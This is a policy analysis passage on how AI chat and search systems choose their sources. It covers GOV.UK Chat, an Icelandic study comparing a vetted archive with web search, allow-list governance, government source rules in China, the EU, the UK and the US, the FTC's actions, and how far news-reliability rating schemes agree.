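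In two trials of GOV.UK Chat, more than 10,000 people asked about 26,000 questions. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% when first measured to 90%, and that the system now answers 88% of the questions within its scope. The team checks facts against GOV.UK, so an answer that repeats a mistake in the official guidance would presumably count as accurate. In the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025), the team tells departments that the chatbot "can only be as good as the content published on GOV.UK".

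The collection also leaves out useful official material. Ross Martin's *Official government AI chatbot to answer tax queries*, written for accountants, notes that it doesn't include the tax authority's manuals and so is unlikely to help beyond basic questions. The collection has a more serious gap for citizens who think a department has made a mistake. The department's guidance explains its own view of the rules, and a tribunal ruling or a welfare charity's advice might help them more. A charity building its own chatbot would rightly choose a different collection.

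### The Icelandic comparison

Einarsson and colleagues compared a closed collection with open web search on the same questions. They studied Evrópuvefur, a state-funded service that belongs to the University of Iceland and has editorial independence. Its archive holds about 670 relevant answers that experts wrote between 2011 and 2013, during Iceland's previous attempt to join the EU.

An AI model wrote 287 questions based on the current debate, and the service answered each one twice, once from the archive and once by searching the web. From May to early July 2026, five reviewers made 551 evaluations covering 449 of the answers. They scored each answer on seven yes-or-no criteria and separately flagged any source they thought unfit.

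| Result | Vetted archive | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations that found the question answered | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Reviewed answers with a flagged source | 16 of 262 (6%) | 65 of 187 (35%) |
| Reasons a reviewer could give for a flag | Outdated | Untrustworthy or irrelevant |
| Factually accurate, where the question was answered | 89% | 85% |
| Relevant sources, where the question was answered | 78% | 65% |
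| Publishable with minor edits, where the question was answered | 87% | 72% |

The archive's main weakness was coverage. Of the 179 questions for which reviewers assessed both answers, the web version alone answered 82 and the archive version alone answered eight. But the archive version seldom guessed. In 87% of the evaluations where reviewers judged a question unanswered, the system had said that its material didn't contain enough information. Einarsson and colleagues think that is close to what people should want from a public service, and it seems better than a confident answer based on a partisan blog.

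A collection frozen in 2013 could not be expected to cover a referendum called in 2026 well, so the 48.5% is weak evidence of what a well-kept archive could do. GOV.UK Chat's 88% suggests that a large, current collection can cover far more, although that figure excludes questions outside its scope. The archive's lead in the last two rows also warrants some caution, because it answered fewer questions, and probably the more settled ones.

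Of the 110 flags on web sources, 87 concerned trust. Reviewers explained 77 of the flags in writing. They most often objected that an outlet was partisan (17 comments), that a page was an opinion piece (16), or that the answer cited a second-hand report when the original was available (15). Few of these complaints were that the page was false. A public service shouldn't rest a factual claim on an opinion piece, even if the piece is accurate.

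Vísir, a mainstream Icelandic news site, illustrates the problem with listing whole sites as approved or rejected. Every Vísir page that reviewers called untrustworthy was an opinion piece by a member of the public, and the site keeps these in a separate section from its news. Approving the whole site would admit those pieces, while rejecting it would exclude the newsroom's reporting.

The 6% and 35% aren't directly comparable, because reviewers could flag archive articles only for being out of date. Reviewers also knew which answers came from the web. Only 82 answers had more than one reviewer, and two reviewers independently flagged a source in just six of those, so nobody knows how often another reviewer would have agreed. Pairs of reviewers agreed 63% of the time on whether an answer was fit to publish.

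Einarsson and colleagues accept that the five student reviewers may have had pro-EU leanings. One comment on a flagged source turned into an argument about the referendum. The 35% figure is probably best read as the share of answers with a source that one informed person found objectionable.

### How the citations changed between runs

The original web answers relied on outlets with relatively right-leaning readers. Einarsson and colleagues used a 2024 national survey to see who reads each Icelandic outlet, then subtracted the left-leaning share of its audience from the right-leaning share. The difference averaged 17 percentage points across the 153 citations they could match to an outlet, compared with close to zero for the whole population.

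They also compared nationalist and internationalist audiences, a divide that mattered more for this vote, and found that the average cited source's audience matched the population. Yet Útvarp Saga, one of only two surveyed outlets with a nationalist-leaning audience, drew the most flags. The survey describes readers, so it can't show whether the cited articles were slanted.

The tilt disappeared in the separate run that tested the trusted-site list, although that run used the same questions, model and search tool as the original test. The model had to return its citations in a fixed format, whereas in the original test it wrote out a reference list. The average audience lean was −0.01 both with and without the list. RÚV, the public broadcaster that the original answers never cited, received 50 citations in each version.

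The runs were also a few days apart, and the study can't separate the effect of the date from the effect of the format. Part of the difference could come from how the two runs recorded links. Still, a deployer that checks its sources before launch and then changes a technical setting may need to check them again.

The list itself had little influence, and about four in five citations still went to unlisted sites. The prompt allowed other reputable sources for anything the list didn't cover, so these citations didn't necessarily violate it. The list has just under 100 entries, mostly official or academic bodies, and includes hardly any Icelandic news outlets.

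Some of the choices are hard to explain. The list includes RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, but not RÚV, Iceland's. It lists European Movement Ireland, a pro-EU membership organisation, under "reputable news outlets", although the same prompt contains a warning against relying on advocacy groups for facts. English Wikipedia is included "for orientation only", but several reviewers objected to any use of Wikipedia.

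Omitting RÚV from the list probably did no harm in the later run, where the broadcaster did equally well with and without the list. But the list is short enough to fit into OpenAI's software filter, and if Evrópuvefur had enforced it that way, the omission would have been a serious mistake, because RÚV, the country's most widely used news source, could never have appeared in an answer.

### Governing an allow-list

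An enforced list therefore needs public rules about how sites get on and off it. (Lists that a government imposes on other people's systems raise further problems.) The first requirement is written criteria, because without them outsiders can't tell whether a site was included or left out by mistake or as a matter of policy. MedlinePlus, the US National Library of Medicine's website for patients, publishes its criteria for linking to outside sites in *Guidelines for Links*. Under these guidelines, a site should offer accurate, science-based information, list advisers with health expertise, and not exist to sell or promote a product, service or belief.

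MedlinePlus also rejects sites that make readers register or pay. The rule suits patients, but it would exclude the subscription journals that a hospital's doctors need. A deployer that borrows a list should find out which readers it was made for.

The list also needs a named person responsible for it. The Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) describes a rule that British central government departments must publish records of their algorithmic tools. GOV.UK Chat's record gives the job title of the senior official responsible and an email address. In its *Information Partner Handbook* (2026), Healthdirect Australia, a publicly run health service, names the manager who deals with its approved partners.

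Those partners number almost 200, according to *About our content* on Pregnancy, Birth and Baby, one of Healthdirect's sites. They include government agencies, research institutes and charities, and Healthdirect Australia publishes the full list in *Information partners*. Its *About information partnership* says that staff assess each organisation's clinical quality and governance before approving it, and that both helpline nurses and the public use the material. Healthdirect and MedlinePlus wrote their rules for health information services rather than for AI search, but a deployer could adapt them without much trouble.

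General criteria aren't enough to explain a particular decision, so each entry should include a short reason. If RTÉ's entry had included one, somebody would probably have asked about RÚV. Rejections should come with a reason too, though this takes a lot of work when many sites apply. In 2009 MedlinePlus was telling people who suggested sites that it received too many requests to reply individually.

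An outlet that the list's keeper rejects should be able to appeal, preferably to someone who didn't make the original decision. The MedlinePlus guidelines don't mention appeals. GOV.UK Chat's record has a section on them, in which officials wrote that the tool makes no decisions and only summarises guidance. That is a fair answer for citizens, since the chatbot can't refuse anyone a benefit, but the team did decide which 100,000 pages to keep. An appeal matters little when the government excludes its own pages, but it matters a good deal more when a public library leaves out a newspaper that criticises the council.

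Outlets also change, as CNET did after its sale, so every entry on the list needs a review date. As of 2023, Healthdirect reviewed most of its health pages editorially and clinically every two years and audited its approved content providers quarterly, according to Healthdirect Australia's *Visitors from 40,000 websites put trust in healthdirect*. A hospital might follow that timetable, but a service that uses news would need to react faster when an outlet changes hands.

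A public log of additions and removals would let outsiders notice patterns, such as the removal of several critical newspapers in the same month. The software would have to write the log for a large collection like GOV.UK Chat's, which changes daily, because nobody could record the changes by hand.

Finally, whoever keeps the list has to decide what the system does when the approved sources don't answer a question. GOV.UK Chat gives either a partial answer that points to the closest guidance or no answer, because its developers think both are better than a misleading one. They also hope to pass some users on to human advisers. Einarsson and colleagues would widen the archive and keep it current, so that the system declines less often.

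A library's chatbot limited to the council's website and the weekly paper could answer the question about Whitlock's vote but might find nothing on Whitlock's business interests. If it refused to answer, the voter would probably ask an ordinary chatbot and perhaps get the lookalike's version. The library could instead let its system search the wider web after telling the voter that the approved sources had no answer. This would be somewhat less reliable, but the voter would know when an answer came from outside the approved list.

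All this is a burden for a small deployer, but testing a list needn't cost much. The Icelandic reviewers earned about €10 per answer, so the 551 evaluations would cost roughly €5,800.

### Whether people choose sources that flatter them

The obvious objection to user choice is that people will pick sources that tell them what they want to hear. There is good evidence that they do this when they search. *Users choose to engage with more partisan news than they are exposed to on Google Search* (Robertson et al., 2023) tracked what Google showed a group of Americans during the 2018 and 2020 elections and what they went on to read. Unreliable news and news that matched their politics both made up a larger share of what they read than of what Google had shown them.

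People may choose sources more carefully when they make a list in advance than when they pick a link in the moment. A person who would click on a link about a miracle cure might still name a national health service when asked which medical sites to trust. Pennycook and Rand's surveys offer some support for this, since supporters of both parties gave low ratings to sites that fabricate stories. But the participants were rating sources for a researcher, and might be less careful when choosing their own news.

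Google's figures on users' choices are inconclusive. People had picked more than 345,000 different Preferred Sources by the time Google extended the setting to AI answers, which suggests that they don't all want the same few outlets. They are twice as likely to click on a source they have chosen, as one would expect if they chose sites they already liked. Google doesn't report how many of the sites are reliable or how closely they match their readers' politics. Einarsson and colleagues list user-set limits among the remedies that still need testing.

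The danger depends partly on whether the user limits the system to certain sources or only tells it to prefer them. If someone restricts ChatGPT's deep research to anti-vaccine websites, its answer might still contradict those sites because of the model's training, but it couldn't look up a medical source as support unless the full-web option was on. Developers could reasonably turn that option on by default for health questions and let users turn it off.

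Deployers can choose sources that flatter them too, and their users may not notice. Someone who buys a political party's newspaper expects it to favour the party, but a party's chatbot could give equally one-sided answers in a neutral tone. The simplest remedy is to state the restriction where users will see it. *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) states that the chatbot uses only GOV.UK guidance, and a party could as easily disclose that its chatbot uses only friendly newspapers.

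Banning one-sided lists would be worse, because somebody would have to decide which lists were balanced enough. People have always been free to read a single newspaper, and it is hard to see why they should lose that freedom when they use an AI system. In practice, effort is more likely to limit user choice. Most people will probably never set up a list, so the developer will go on choosing their sources by default.

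## The case for government rules

Private schemes for judging sources bind only those who adopt them. A developer's source policy applies only to that developer, NewsGuard's scores matter only to companies that license them, and a library's approved list covers only the library's chatbot. Supporters of government rules argue that a few companies' choices now shape what the public knows, and that only a public authority can bind all of them. A legislature can require a company to explain its choices, give a rejected newspaper a right of appeal, and fine a firm that refuses to comply. Voters can also remove legislators who make bad rules, but they can't remove the head of a search company.

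People with very different politics hold this view. Blackburn (2026), a Republican senator, told Apple that it had a responsibility to offer information without favouring a party, and asked how a publisher left out of Apple's news app could appeal. European legislators say their rules protect independent journalism, and China's government says its rules protect public order.

### China's approved outlets

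The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, publishes a list of news providers whose reports other websites may republish. The October 2021 edition had 1,358 entries, about four times as many as the 2016 edition, and included party newspapers, state broadcasters and government departments' news accounts. Under rules from 2017, a site that republishes news about politics, the economy, military matters or foreign affairs must take it from an approved provider, name the source and leave the meaning unchanged.

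China's measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require developers to use data from lawful sources and to uphold "core socialist values" in what their systems produce. Under an accompanying technical standard, a developer must assess each source before collecting from it, and reject the whole source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. The harmful categories include pornography, violence, inciting subversion, and undermining national unity. In effect, the standard rates sources on a mix of safety and political acceptability.

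The 5% test covers training, not live search. The 2023 measures leave news publishing to the existing rules, so a chatbot that reprints a news report presumably has to take it from an approved provider. The rules are less clear for a chatbot that paraphrases several reports at once.

The list of providers has engineering advantages because it is public, a program could load it as an allow-list, and one regulator enforces it. But being on the list shows only that the state permits an outlet, not that the outlet is accurate. In 2021 the regulator dropped Caixin, a business publication known for investigations, including early reporting on COVID-19 in Wuhan. A search system that followed the list would have lost one of the better sources on Chinese officials' mistakes. If Dana Whitlock's council kept a list like this, the weekly paper would need approval from the people it reports on.

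### Protection and prominence in Europe

The European Media Freedom Act, most of which took effect in August 2025, protects a type of publisher without naming any. Article 18 applies to very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A publisher can declare to such a platform that it

- discloses its owners,
- is editorially independent of governments and parties,
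- answers to a regulator or a recognised self-regulatory body, and
- doesn't publish AI-generated material without human review.

If the platform accepts the declaration, it must give the publisher its reasons and normally 24 hours to reply before suspending or restricting content for breaking the platform's terms. It can still suspend or restrict the content afterwards. The procedure does not cover illegal content and some other cases.

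The declaration, like a Journalism Trust Initiative certificate, covers how an outlet is run, not whether its stories are true. Critics call it a media privilege and worry that propagandists will submit one. The requirement to answer to a regulator or press council should stop some of them, though it offers less protection where the government controls the regulator.

Article 18 barely applies to AI answers. EU law puts search engines in a separate category from platforms, so Google's AI Overviews appear to fall outside the article. Its wording also fits poorly, because an AI system that answers from three newspapers and leaves out a fourth has chosen among sources, not suspended the fourth for breaking its terms. A chatbot built into a social network, such as Grok on X, would be a harder case if the company had shut a declared newspaper out of both the chatbot and the network.

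Britain's Media Act 2024 requires popular smart-television systems to make public-service broadcasters' apps, such as BBC iPlayer, easy to find. In July 2025 Ofcom, the media regulator, recommended that YouTube also give prominence to public-service programmes, especially news and children's shows, on fair commercial terms, and it saw a strong case for legislation.

The act and that proposal both cover menus and feeds, where a viewer can ignore the item at the top, but not what a chatbot writes. A prominence rule for AI could make a modest change by requiring a BBC link beside the answer, or it could require the model to rely on the BBC's report, which would partly dictate the answer. The law would also have to settle payment, since the BBC threatened the AI search company Perplexity with legal action in 2025 over unlicensed use of its articles.

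Supporters of a prominence rule could point to the original Icelandic test, where it would have kept RÚV, the public broadcaster, from being left out. But the rule would not help the weekly paper that covers Whitlock, and might rank it below a national broadcaster that has never sent a reporter to the town.

### Neutrality as a condition of sale

American rules so far name no outlets. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that tells federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars it from manipulating answers "in favor of ideological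 dogmas". Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

That December the White House budget director told agencies how to apply the order. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) requires every new contract for a language model to include the two principles, and allows an agency to end the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Vendors must supply basic documents, such as a summary of the model's training and risks, and a way for users to report biased answers. Agencies may also ask about features that make the model cite its sources, but they don't have to. The guidance exempts national security systems and expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

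The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) turned this into a contract clause that took effect in May. The contractor promises to promote accuracy by methods that include "curated data sources", and to keep the system's default answers from favouring any party or viewpoint. The contractor must also test for bias, for example with matched prompts, and the department can withhold payment if a problem goes unfixed.

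Someone has to curate the sources, and the clause doesn't specify a standard for doing so. Suppose a contractor removes every outlet that a rating organisation scores below 60, and most of those outlets turn out to be on one side of politics. The contractor could argue that it had met the accuracy requirement, the department could argue that it had broken the neutrality requirement, and the clause provides no way to decide who is right.

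The General Services Administration, which runs much of the government's purchasing, drafted a more detailed clause. Its *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would require "complete source attribution" whenever a system retrieves documents, with direct links and the relevant excerpts. This is the most useful American proposal on sources, because an official could check which pages an answer came from. But the draft would also let the government run its own tests for bias and truthfulness without disclosing them, so a contractor could fail without learning which questions its system got wrong.

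The GSA revised the draft and asked for comments in June 2026, and the draft was still a proposal in August. A central complaint in the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) is that most contractors build on another company's model, so they can't guarantee that the model is neutral or force its developer to reveal the steps behind an answer.

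The government has a good defence of these purchasing rules because it is acting as a deployer. Just as a hospital may insist that its assistant rely on medical journals, an agency may insist that its assistant be non-partisan. Even Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), three advocacy groups that oppose wider neutrality rules, accept that the order may well be lawful for models the government buys. The rules could still affect other users, because a developer may find it cheaper to adjust one model for everybody than to maintain a separate one for the government.

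### The letter to Apple

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law, has tried to influence companies that don't sell to the government. On February 11, 2026, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, about Apple News, the app that comes installed on iPhones. In the passages that MRC Free Speech America (2026) reproduced, Ferguson wrote that "the FTC is not the speech police" and couldn't make Apple curate news to suit any ideology, but that it could act against companies that mislead their customers.

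The FTC lists three ways in which favouring or suppressing news because of its politics might break the law. The practice might contradict the company's terms of service. It might go against what consumers reasonably expect, which would make failing to disclose it a material omission. Or it might cause substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh.

As evidence, Ferguson cited a New York Post article and the Media Research Center, a conservative press-monitoring group that had been campaigning about Apple News for months. The group's researchers had logged the app's top 20 stories each morning in January, 620 in all, and looked up each outlet's political lean in ratings from AllSides, a private firm. According to MacTech's *Apple News accused of promoting left-leaning media outlets* (2026), 440 stories came from left-leaning outlets, 180 from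 centrist ones and none from right-leaning ones.

AllSides took no part in that study but has made its own counts. Its *Apple News Continues to Show Left-Wing Bias* (2026) covers two sections that Apple's editors choose and users can't personalise. NewsBusters' *Apple News After Viral MRC Study, Ups Right-Leaning Outlets Inclusion* (2026) describes how the Media Research Center repeated its count in February.

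| Count | What it covered | From left-leaning outlets | From right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllSides, October 2025 | Top Stories and Trending Stories, over two weeks | 50% | 2% |
| Media Research Center, January 2026 | 620 top morning stories | 71% | 0% |
| Media Research Center, February 2026 | 530 top morning stories from outlets with a rating | 75% | 1.5% |

The counts agree well enough to show that Apple's editors rarely feature outlets that AllSides places on the right. But the finding of zero stories from such outlets depends on how the Wall Street Journal is rated. Apple featured 54 Journal stories in January, and AllSides rates the Journal as centrist, although its editorial page is conservative. If the Journal were placed on the right, the share would be about 9%. Labels for outlets on the left are also open to argument. The Media Research Center's list of "leftist"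 outlets included the Associated Press, according to the AP's own *Trump's FTC chief says he's not the 'speech police'* (2026).

The labels also apply to whole outlets, whatever the article is about. The eight right-leaning items in the February count included Fox News reports on colon cancer and a delayed NASA launch. Reports like these improve Apple's score without giving readers a conservative view.

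A count of political lean also can't explain why the editors passed an outlet over. They might have disliked its politics, doubted its accuracy or preferred a competitor's version of the same story. AllSides says it didn't investigate whether the imbalance was intentional. Ferguson's case needs more than an imbalance, because the alleged offence is misleading customers. *Trump FTC wants Apple News to promote more Fox News* points out that the letter identifies no specific term that Apple broke. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Warns Apple That Liberal Bias in Apple News May Violate FTC* (2026) adds that the app carries Fox News and lets users choose outlets, which weakens any claim that users couldn't avoid the harm.

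The letter may have worked anyway. The first right-leaning story in the Media Research Center's February count appeared two days after Ferguson wrote, and seven more followed by the end of the month. The timing doesn't prove that Apple was responding to him, but if it was, an official changed the choice of news on millions of phones without showing that anyone had broken the law. He also used a private firm's labels while the FTC was taking action against NewsGuard, another private rater.

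### The proposed statement on AI answers

In July 2026 the FTC proposed applying similar reasoning to chatbots. It approved the draft by two votes to none and took comments until July 31 (FTC, 2026). A December 2025 executive order had directed it to issue a statement on state laws that require changes to AI models' "truthful outputs".

PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) sets out the FTC's argument that a company deceives customers if it secretly steers its AI system's answers towards an ideological goal, even to comply with a state law such as Colorado's rules against algorithmic discrimination. Honest mistakes don't count as deception. Since 1984 the FTC has treated a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the consumer's decisions. AI companies advertise accuracy. Anthropic has called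 Claude "safe, accurate, and secure", and xAI has marketed Grok as "truth-seeking", so customers expect the system to try for the best answer.

A company can still pursue other goals if it tells people clearly and repeatedly. A line in the terms of service wouldn't be enough.

When applied to sources, the theory depends on the developer's motive. A developer might give an outlet less weight for the sake of accuracy, because the outlet often publishes falsehoods. The FTC's objection applies when the developer does so because it dislikes the outlet's politics and doesn't tell anyone. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, so the safest course for a developer would be to publish its criteria for sources.

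The FTC's draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) is not law. At the end of August, the official record still listed it as a proposal with no effective date. A policy statement is normally an agency's least binding form of guidance, according to BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), and this one only signals how the FTC intends to use its existing powers.

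Public Knowledge and its two partners want the FTC to withdraw it. They argue that a language model has no neutral original state to return to, because turning a raw model into a useful assistant takes human choices throughout. They see no clear way to apply the word "accurate" to a whole model or a search engine's algorithm, rather than to a single statement. They also ask readers to imagine an agency ordering newspapers with an undisclosed ideology to change their editing or print a permanent disclaimer. And they doubt that the FTC would be even-handed, since its examples of distortion are "equity" and attempts to correct "historical injustices".

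Sayyed (2026) agrees that AI companies have no exemption from consumer law but argues that the FTC must prove any implied promise of accuracy. That seems right, because if a company advertises that it ranks news without political favour and secretly does the opposite, a court can find that it lied without deciding which newspapers are good. The FTC has to decide more questions of truth itself as it moves from enforcing specific promises to enforcing a general expectation of truth.

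The three groups warn that a future Commission could use the same power to declare a model's answers on climate science or vaccine safety deceptive. A change of government had already altered what one official source told the public about vaccines.

### The vaccine page

For years the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) told parents on its website that studies had found no link between vaccines and autism. On November 19, 2025, the agency rewrote the page. It now called the statement that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that studies had not ruled out the possibility. The agency kept the old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", but added an asterisk and attributed the decision to keep it to an agreement with the chairman of the Senate health committee. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines,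 told the New York Times that he had ordered the change.

The standard of proof had changed, though no new study had overturned the old ones. In 2019, for instance, Anders Hviid and colleagues reported on 657,461 Danish children and found that those who had received the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine were no more likely to be diagnosed with autism than those who had not. The estimated risk was 7% lower for vaccinated children, but the margin of error included no difference. No study can rule out every possible effect in every child, so if that is the standard, almost any reassurance can be called unproven.

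A rule that told AI systems to trust official health sources would have put the new wording into every product at once. Private systems are exposed too, since the CDC is one of the five sites that OpenAI's sample filter allows for a medical question, and *Whose Facts Win?* found that models tend to favour government sources when sources conflict. But a hospital that chooses its own sources can remove the CDC in an afternoon, while one bound by law would have to wait for the government to change the rule.

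It isn't clear how AI systems treated the page after the rewrite. A model trained earlier would have learned from years of the old wording and the research behind it, while a live search would have returned the new text. Some systems may have repeated the CDC, and others may have reported that the agency now disagreed with most medical bodies. To find out, someone would need to compare answers to the same questions from before and after November 19, with a record of the pages each system cited.

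The page is also a hard case for the federal purchasing rules. Suppose an official asks a government chatbot whether vaccines cause autism, and it replies that large studies have found no link and that the CDC's page misrepresents them. This answer seems to fit the July 2025 order well, since the order puts scientific inquiry first and doesn't tell models to defer to agencies. But the agency buying the chatbot judges whether the contractor has complied and can withhold payment, so a cautious contractor might tone the answer down without being asked.

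Rules about disclosure are less vulnerable to a change of government than rules about whom to believe. A law could require an AI system to name its sources, show when each page last changed, and log any change to its approved list. A parent asking about vaccines would then have seen that the CDC's text dated from November 2025. To show that the research pointed the other way, the system would also have to cite something like the Danish study beside the official page, and someone would still have to decide that the study was worth citing.

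## Whether rating schemes agree and what they measure

If separate rating schemes give outlets the same ratings, it matters less which scheme an AI system uses or who chooses it. A developer that licensed NewsGuard's scores and a library that preferred Media Bias/Fact Check would then trust mostly the same outlets.

Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, compared six sets of expert ratings to test whether they agree. Together the sets covered 11,520 web domains. NewsGuard rated 8,178 domains, Media Bias/Fact Check rated 3,216, Ad Fontes Media rated 283, and the eight fact-checkers in Pennycook and Rand's 2019 study rated 60. The other two sets were compilations. Jana Lasser and colleagues had gathered 4,767 domains from existing lists, and the Iffy Index listed 1,388 unreliable sites.

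The researchers converted every set of ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, and the correlations between pairs ranged from 0.32 to 0.86. The Iffy Index probably explains the weakest ones. It lists only bad sites, so the researchers gave 0 to every site on it and 1 to all others, including one that the fact-checkers had scored at 0. Using separate data, Broniatowski, Kerchner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check (*Twitter and Facebook posts about COVID-19 are less likely to spread misinformation*, 2022).

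The table gives some of the scores that Lin and colleagues published.

| Outlet | NewsGuard | Media Bias/Fact Check | Ad Fontes Media | Eight fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Chicago Tribune | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Fox News | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Breitbart | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Common Dreams | Not published | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
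| Before It's News | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

All four raters put the New York Times far above Before It's News. They disagree much more about the Chicago Tribune and Common Dreams, a left-wing site. If an AI system excluded every source scoring below 0.60, NewsGuard's usual cut-off, Fox News would pass only on Ad Fontes Media's scores.

The same cut-off would exclude 80% of the domains that the fact-checkers rated but only 29% of those that Ad Fontes Media rated. Most of this difference probably comes from the choice of sites rather than from how strict the raters were. Pennycook and Rand chose 60 sites for the fact-checkers to rate, and deliberately picked hyper-partisan or fabricated news sites for two-thirds of them.

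Much of the agreement may come from the easy cases, as in Pennycook and Rand's surveys. NewsGuard's scores for sites shared on French, German and Italian Twitter tended to cluster at the two ends of the scale, according to *Misinformation and Polarization around COVID-19 vaccines in France, Germany, and Italy* (2024).

Lin and colleagues also combined the ratings into one score. Few domains had a rating from every scheme, so the researchers first used software to predict the missing ratings from the existing ones. They then used principal component analysis to find the single scale that captures as much as possible of the variation across all the sets of ratings. This scale captured 68% of the variation. On it, Reuters scores 1.00, the New York Times 0.86, Fox News 0.53 and Infowars 0.05.

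Averaging reduces the influence of any one rater's quirks, which makes the combined score attractive to a developer that doesn't want to depend on a single company. But the researchers tried several ways of filling the gaps and kept the version in which the schemes agreed best, so the agreement in the completed data partly results from that choice. The correlations of 0.32 to 0.86 are unaffected because they come from the original ratings. The combined score also reflects political balance as well as reliability, because some of the ratings that went into it measured balance. An outlet can therefore presumably score lower for being partisan even when its facts are right.

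### Stable scores

*Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard* (Lühring, Metzler and colleagues, 2025) tracks NewsGuard's database from March 2019 to September 2024. The database grew from 2,375 sources to 12,288 over that period. The average score fell from 71.8 to 63.6, mainly because NewsGuard added low-scoring sources rather than marking down existing ones. Scores and coverage have been fairly stable since 2022. NewsGuard reviewed each source every 249 days on average, but a score changed only about every 570 days.

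The researchers also searched by hand for American, British and German news sites that NewsGuard had missed. They found almost none with substantial traffic, according to *NewsGuard* (2025), a summary from the Complexity Science Hub, the Vienna institute where several of them work.

A developer could therefore load the scores without worrying that they would be out of date in a month. But a label of "trustworthy" or "untrustworthy" is less stable than the score behind it. When Lühring and colleagues repeated an earlier study of politicians' links using the 2024 database, the share of the German party AfD's links rated untrustworthy roughly doubled. Almost all of the increase came from one tabloid, Bild, whose score had fallen below the 60-point threshold.

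Stable scores can still be wrong, like a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy. In a conference presentation, *Best Practices for Source-Based Research on News Trustworthiness* (2025), the same researchers call NewsGuard the most comprehensive list available but add that "it's not reproducible, and we can't validate it".

### Why raters can agree and still be wrong

Some of the schemes are based partly or wholly on others. The Iffy Index takes its sites from those that Media Bias/Fact Check rates low. Lasser's compilation also drew on Media Bias/Fact Check, along with BuzzFeed News, PolitiFact and several other lists (*From alternative conceptions of honesty to alternative facts*, 2022). So at most four of the six sets that Lin and colleagues compared were independent.

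Researchers have continued to copy from existing lists. In *CRED-1*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) built a dataset of 2,672 domains from Iffy's list and an older one, OpenSources. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) uses Iffy+, which merges lists from BuzzFeed, FactCheck.org, PolitiFact, Wikipedia and Media Bias/Fact Check. If Media Bias/Fact Check misjudged a small site, the mistake could appear in several of these lists and look like independent confirmation. Such a mistake is quite possible, because Media Bias/Fact Check may base a site's factual rating on as few as ten headlines and five stories, according to *Polarization and reliability of news sources in Wikipedia* (2022).

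Raters can also agree because they reward the same outward signs of professionalism. Many outlets lose points with NewsGuard for reasons that have little to do with their reporting. NewsWhip's *How NewsGuard monitors 8,000 websites to combat misinformation* notes that the problem is often just the website's navigation. Two raters who both look for named owners and a corrections page will tend to agree, even if neither checks whether the reporting is accurate.

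Lin and colleagues think the agreement suggests that the differences between outlets are real. That seems likely, because a newsroom that publishes its corrections is probably more careful in other ways too. They accept that averaging can't remove a bias that all the raters share. Finding such a bias requires comparing the ratings with the articles.

### Comparing ratings with articles

Broniatowski and colleagues sorted 3,000 Twitter and Facebook posts from spring 2020 by the NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check ratings of the sites they linked to. They then read the posts and marked those with egregious falsehoods, conspiracy theories or misleading data about COVID-19. They found such material in 5.3% of posts that linked to "more credible" sites. The rate for posts that linked to "not credible" sites was 3.67 times as high, or about 20%.

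The ratings separate the worst sites from the best, but about four in five posts linking to the worst sites contained no blatant falsehood. Blatant falsehoods appeared in 8.5% of posts linking to sites in the middle and 7.3% of posts linking to unrated ones, and neither rate differed significantly from the rate for the best sites. Some of the falsehoods in the top group were in news reports that described a conspiracy theory or tried to debunk it.

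*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* gives similar evidence for popular news articles. Each day, the researchers picked the most popular article from each of five groups of sites, three of them low-quality, and sent it to professional fact-checkers. In one batch of 155 articles, the fact-checkers judged 102 true, 37 false or misleading, and 16 impossible to determine. About 93 of the 155 should have come from low-quality sites. Even if all 53 articles not judged true came from those sites, the fact-checkers would still have judged about 40 articles from low-quality sites true.

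The fact-checkers agreed with one another only moderately, at 0.42 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is full agreement. Judgments of individual articles are therefore also an imperfect standard for testing ratings.

An older study, *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots*, found a higher rate of misinformation on low-rated sites. Researchers sampled articles from 120 such sites and judged the vast majority to be "some type of misinformation". That category is much broader than egregious falsehoods about COVID-19, which may explain most of the difference. Fact-checking and news organisations had also singled out those 120 sites for routinely publishing misinformation.

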